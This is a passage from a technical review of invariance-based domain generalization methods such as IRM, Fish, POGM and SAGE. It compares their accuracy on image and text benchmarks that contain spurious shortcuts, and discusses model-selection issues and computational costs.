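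The part of SAGE that compares environments and adds noise contributed little in the paper's one test of it. On OfficeHome, SAGE scored 87.1% with the noise and 86.8% without it, while plain averaging scored 84.1%. It is also unclear how the flatness part works at the published settings. With $\rho$ at one millionth, the uphill move changes a 768 by 768 weight matrix by about 0.003% of its size, which would normally barely change the gradient.

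Ballas and Diou also used SAGE to train one network on several tasks, such as labelling the parts of a street scene and estimating their distance. SAGE improved three standard ways of combining the tasks' gradients. When they added it to SAMO, which already looks for flat minima, average performance fell in five of six comparisons.

### Why the gains on photographs are small

One explanation is that the benchmarks have too few environments to compare. PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita have four each, which leaves three for training when one is held out for testing. With three environments, even an AND-mask that requires full agreement keeps a quarter of the gradient components whose signs are random. IRM's guarantees for linear models also require more environments than shortcuts, and photographs probably contain far more than three shortcuts.

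Pretraining matters more than the choice of method. Do and colleagues used ResNets, an older type of image network, while Ballas and Diou started from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. On the same five collections, plain averaging scored 65.0% with ResNets and 75.5% with CLIP, even though the ResNet comparison used the more generous test-domain selection. The gap was about 18 points on OfficeHome and DomainNet, which contain clip art along with product pictures or sketches, but only 3 points on the camera traps. CLIP's pretraining data presumably included many sketches and clip-art images, so a held-out environment of sketches is hardly new to it.

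There may also be no shortcut that varies across the environments. In PACS, the environments differ in style. If dogs are about as common among the sketches as among the photographs, style barely helps predict the label, so a method that removes unreliable clues has almost nothing to remove. The model's main difficulty is that a sketched dog looks unlike a photographed one.

Research on text supports this explanation. Grunenwald and colleagues describe work by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), who tested IRM on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but it did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

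### Strong shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues built such environments for three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** the program inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". It matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test.
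- **Confounding:** a hidden random variable influenced both the label and the inserted feature. The feature followed that variable in 99% and 90% of training examples and always contradicted it in the test.
- **Selection bias:** the researchers picked examples so that an existing trait matched the label in 70% and 90% of training examples and in none of the test examples.

They trained only a final linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model whose own weights stayed fixed. Averaged over the three tasks, the accuracies were:

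| Shortcut | Familiar data, plain averaging | Familiar data, IRM | Reversed shortcut, plain averaging | Reversed shortcut, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 81.2% | 77.2% | 22.7% | 73.3% |
| Confounding | 82.4% | 76.5% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| Selection bias | 85.4% | 79.5% | 50.3% | 75.3% |

IRM did better than plain averaging on the reversed data in all nine combinations of task and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Even a small difference in the shortcut's strength between the two training environments often helped, and larger differences tended to help more. When the strength was the same in both environments, IRM could not detect the shortcut.

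The confounding result is less secure than the other two. When Grunenwald and colleagues searched for a good penalty weight, plain averaging beat IRM in all twelve confounding comparisons, although they state the opposite in the text. In the label-generated tests, they also added label noise before dividing the data into environments. Both environments therefore had the same amount of noise, which suits IRM.

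They then used shortcuts that carry some meaning of their own. From 397,000 short biographies, they chose ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse. In training, a person's gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99% of examples in one environment and 80% in the other. In the test, it never matched. IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%, with gains on every pair. The gain was larger for similar professions, whose biographies offer fewer other clues. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, still below chance.

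In film reviews, the added shortcut was an actor's name, with Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. A strong IRM penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% when the name contradicted the review, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unaltered reviews. A weaker penalty gave the best accuracy over all test reviews, 74.5%, compared with 73.9% for plain averaging.

These experiments and the Colored MNIST scores in DomainBed contradict the claim that invariance methods never beat plain averaging. But the researchers created or strengthened the shortcuts themselves, and training only a linear layer on fixed features avoids the difficulty of learning good features. Grunenwald and colleagues leave natural environments and full fine-tuning to future work.

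When the sources of the data are known, a simpler remedy may be enough: removing the link between source and label from the training data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* tests nineteen methods, including IRM and Fish, on text where that link changes after training. It measures the link by dividing the rate of an outcome in one source by its rate in the other. For the pneumonia X-rays in the first section, with rates of 34% and 1.2%, the ratio is about 28. Removing the link, for example by resampling until the ratio is 1, remained a strong baseline. But resampling can't remove a shortcut that works within each source, such as grass in photographs from a single country.

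### Choosing a model without test data

Choosing settings by accuracy on familiar data, as is usual, works against these methods. In the text study, plain averaging was more accurate on such data in all nine combinations, so anyone choosing between the methods this way would have rejected IRM every time. Grunenwald and colleagues instead chose the penalty weight by its accuracy on the reversed data. Most of the weights they tried gave similar results, so a rough guess might have been enough for the inserted words. With the actors' names, overall accuracy differed by four points between weights of 10 and 100.

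Holding out one of the two training environments would not have solved the problem. The inserted word matches the label in most examples in both environments, so a model that relies on it would also do well on the held-out one. IRM would also have only one environment left to train on, with no other to compare it with.

In DomainBed, how a model is selected can matter more than how it is trained. With the same step size of 0.5, POGM averaged 70.5% under test-domain selection and 66.9% under training-domain selection. This 3.6-point drop exceeds its 3-point lead over plain averaging. Its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 51.4% on Colored MNIST and from 53.9% to 46.5% on the camera traps. Because Do and colleagues give no training-domain scores for the other methods, we can't tell whether POGM would still lead under training-domain selection.

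The actor experiment suggests a way around this when researchers already suspect a particular shortcut. They can change that clue in a set of examples, leave the rest of the text alone, and measure how much accuracy changes. This does not reveal shortcuts nobody has thought of.

### Time, memory and accuracy

Papers on these methods report final accuracy much more consistently than cost:

| Method | Extra work | Reported effect on training time | Extra settings |
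|---|---|---|---|
| AND-mask | A separate gradient for each environment | More rounds needed in federated learning | Threshold |
| IRMv1 | Differentiating a gradient | None in the text study | Penalty weight and when to raise it |
| Fish | Steps on the environments in sequence | About $E$ times as long | Two step sizes |
| Fishr | Gradients of individual examples in the last layer | 2.7% to 6.5% longer | Penalty weight and when to raise it |
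| POGM | Separate training on each environment | None | $\kappa$, outer step size and number of local steps |
| SAGE | A second pass through the network | About twice as long per step, an estimate | $\rho$ and $\gamma$ |

Do and colleagues claim that POGM is efficient because its work grows with $2E$, whereas the work of comparing all pairs of environments grows with $E(E-1)/2$. Taken literally, these counts favour POGM only when there are more than five training environments. DomainBed's largest collections have six environments, which leaves five for training, so by this measure POGM saves nothing on DomainBed.

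Memory becomes a problem in large models. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 28 GB, so keeping a separate gradient for each of three environments takes 84 GB. Do and colleagues warn that POGM may run out of memory on very large models, but they give no figures.

The recent studies also don't measure how long a method takes to reach a given accuracy in a new environment, which is the measure of convergence speed that matters most to users. Do and colleagues trained every method for the same number of steps, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained both of theirs for 25,000 steps. Readers can't tell from these results whether a method learns the wrong features or needs longer to learn the right ones.

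In the text study, IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points of accuracy on familiar data. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut reverses after deployment. Based on the averages in the earlier table, IRM makes fewer errors overall if more than about 7% of new texts have a reversed label-generated shortcut. For confounding and selection bias, the threshold is about 20%. These thresholds would be higher if the shortcut became less reliable instead of reversing completely.
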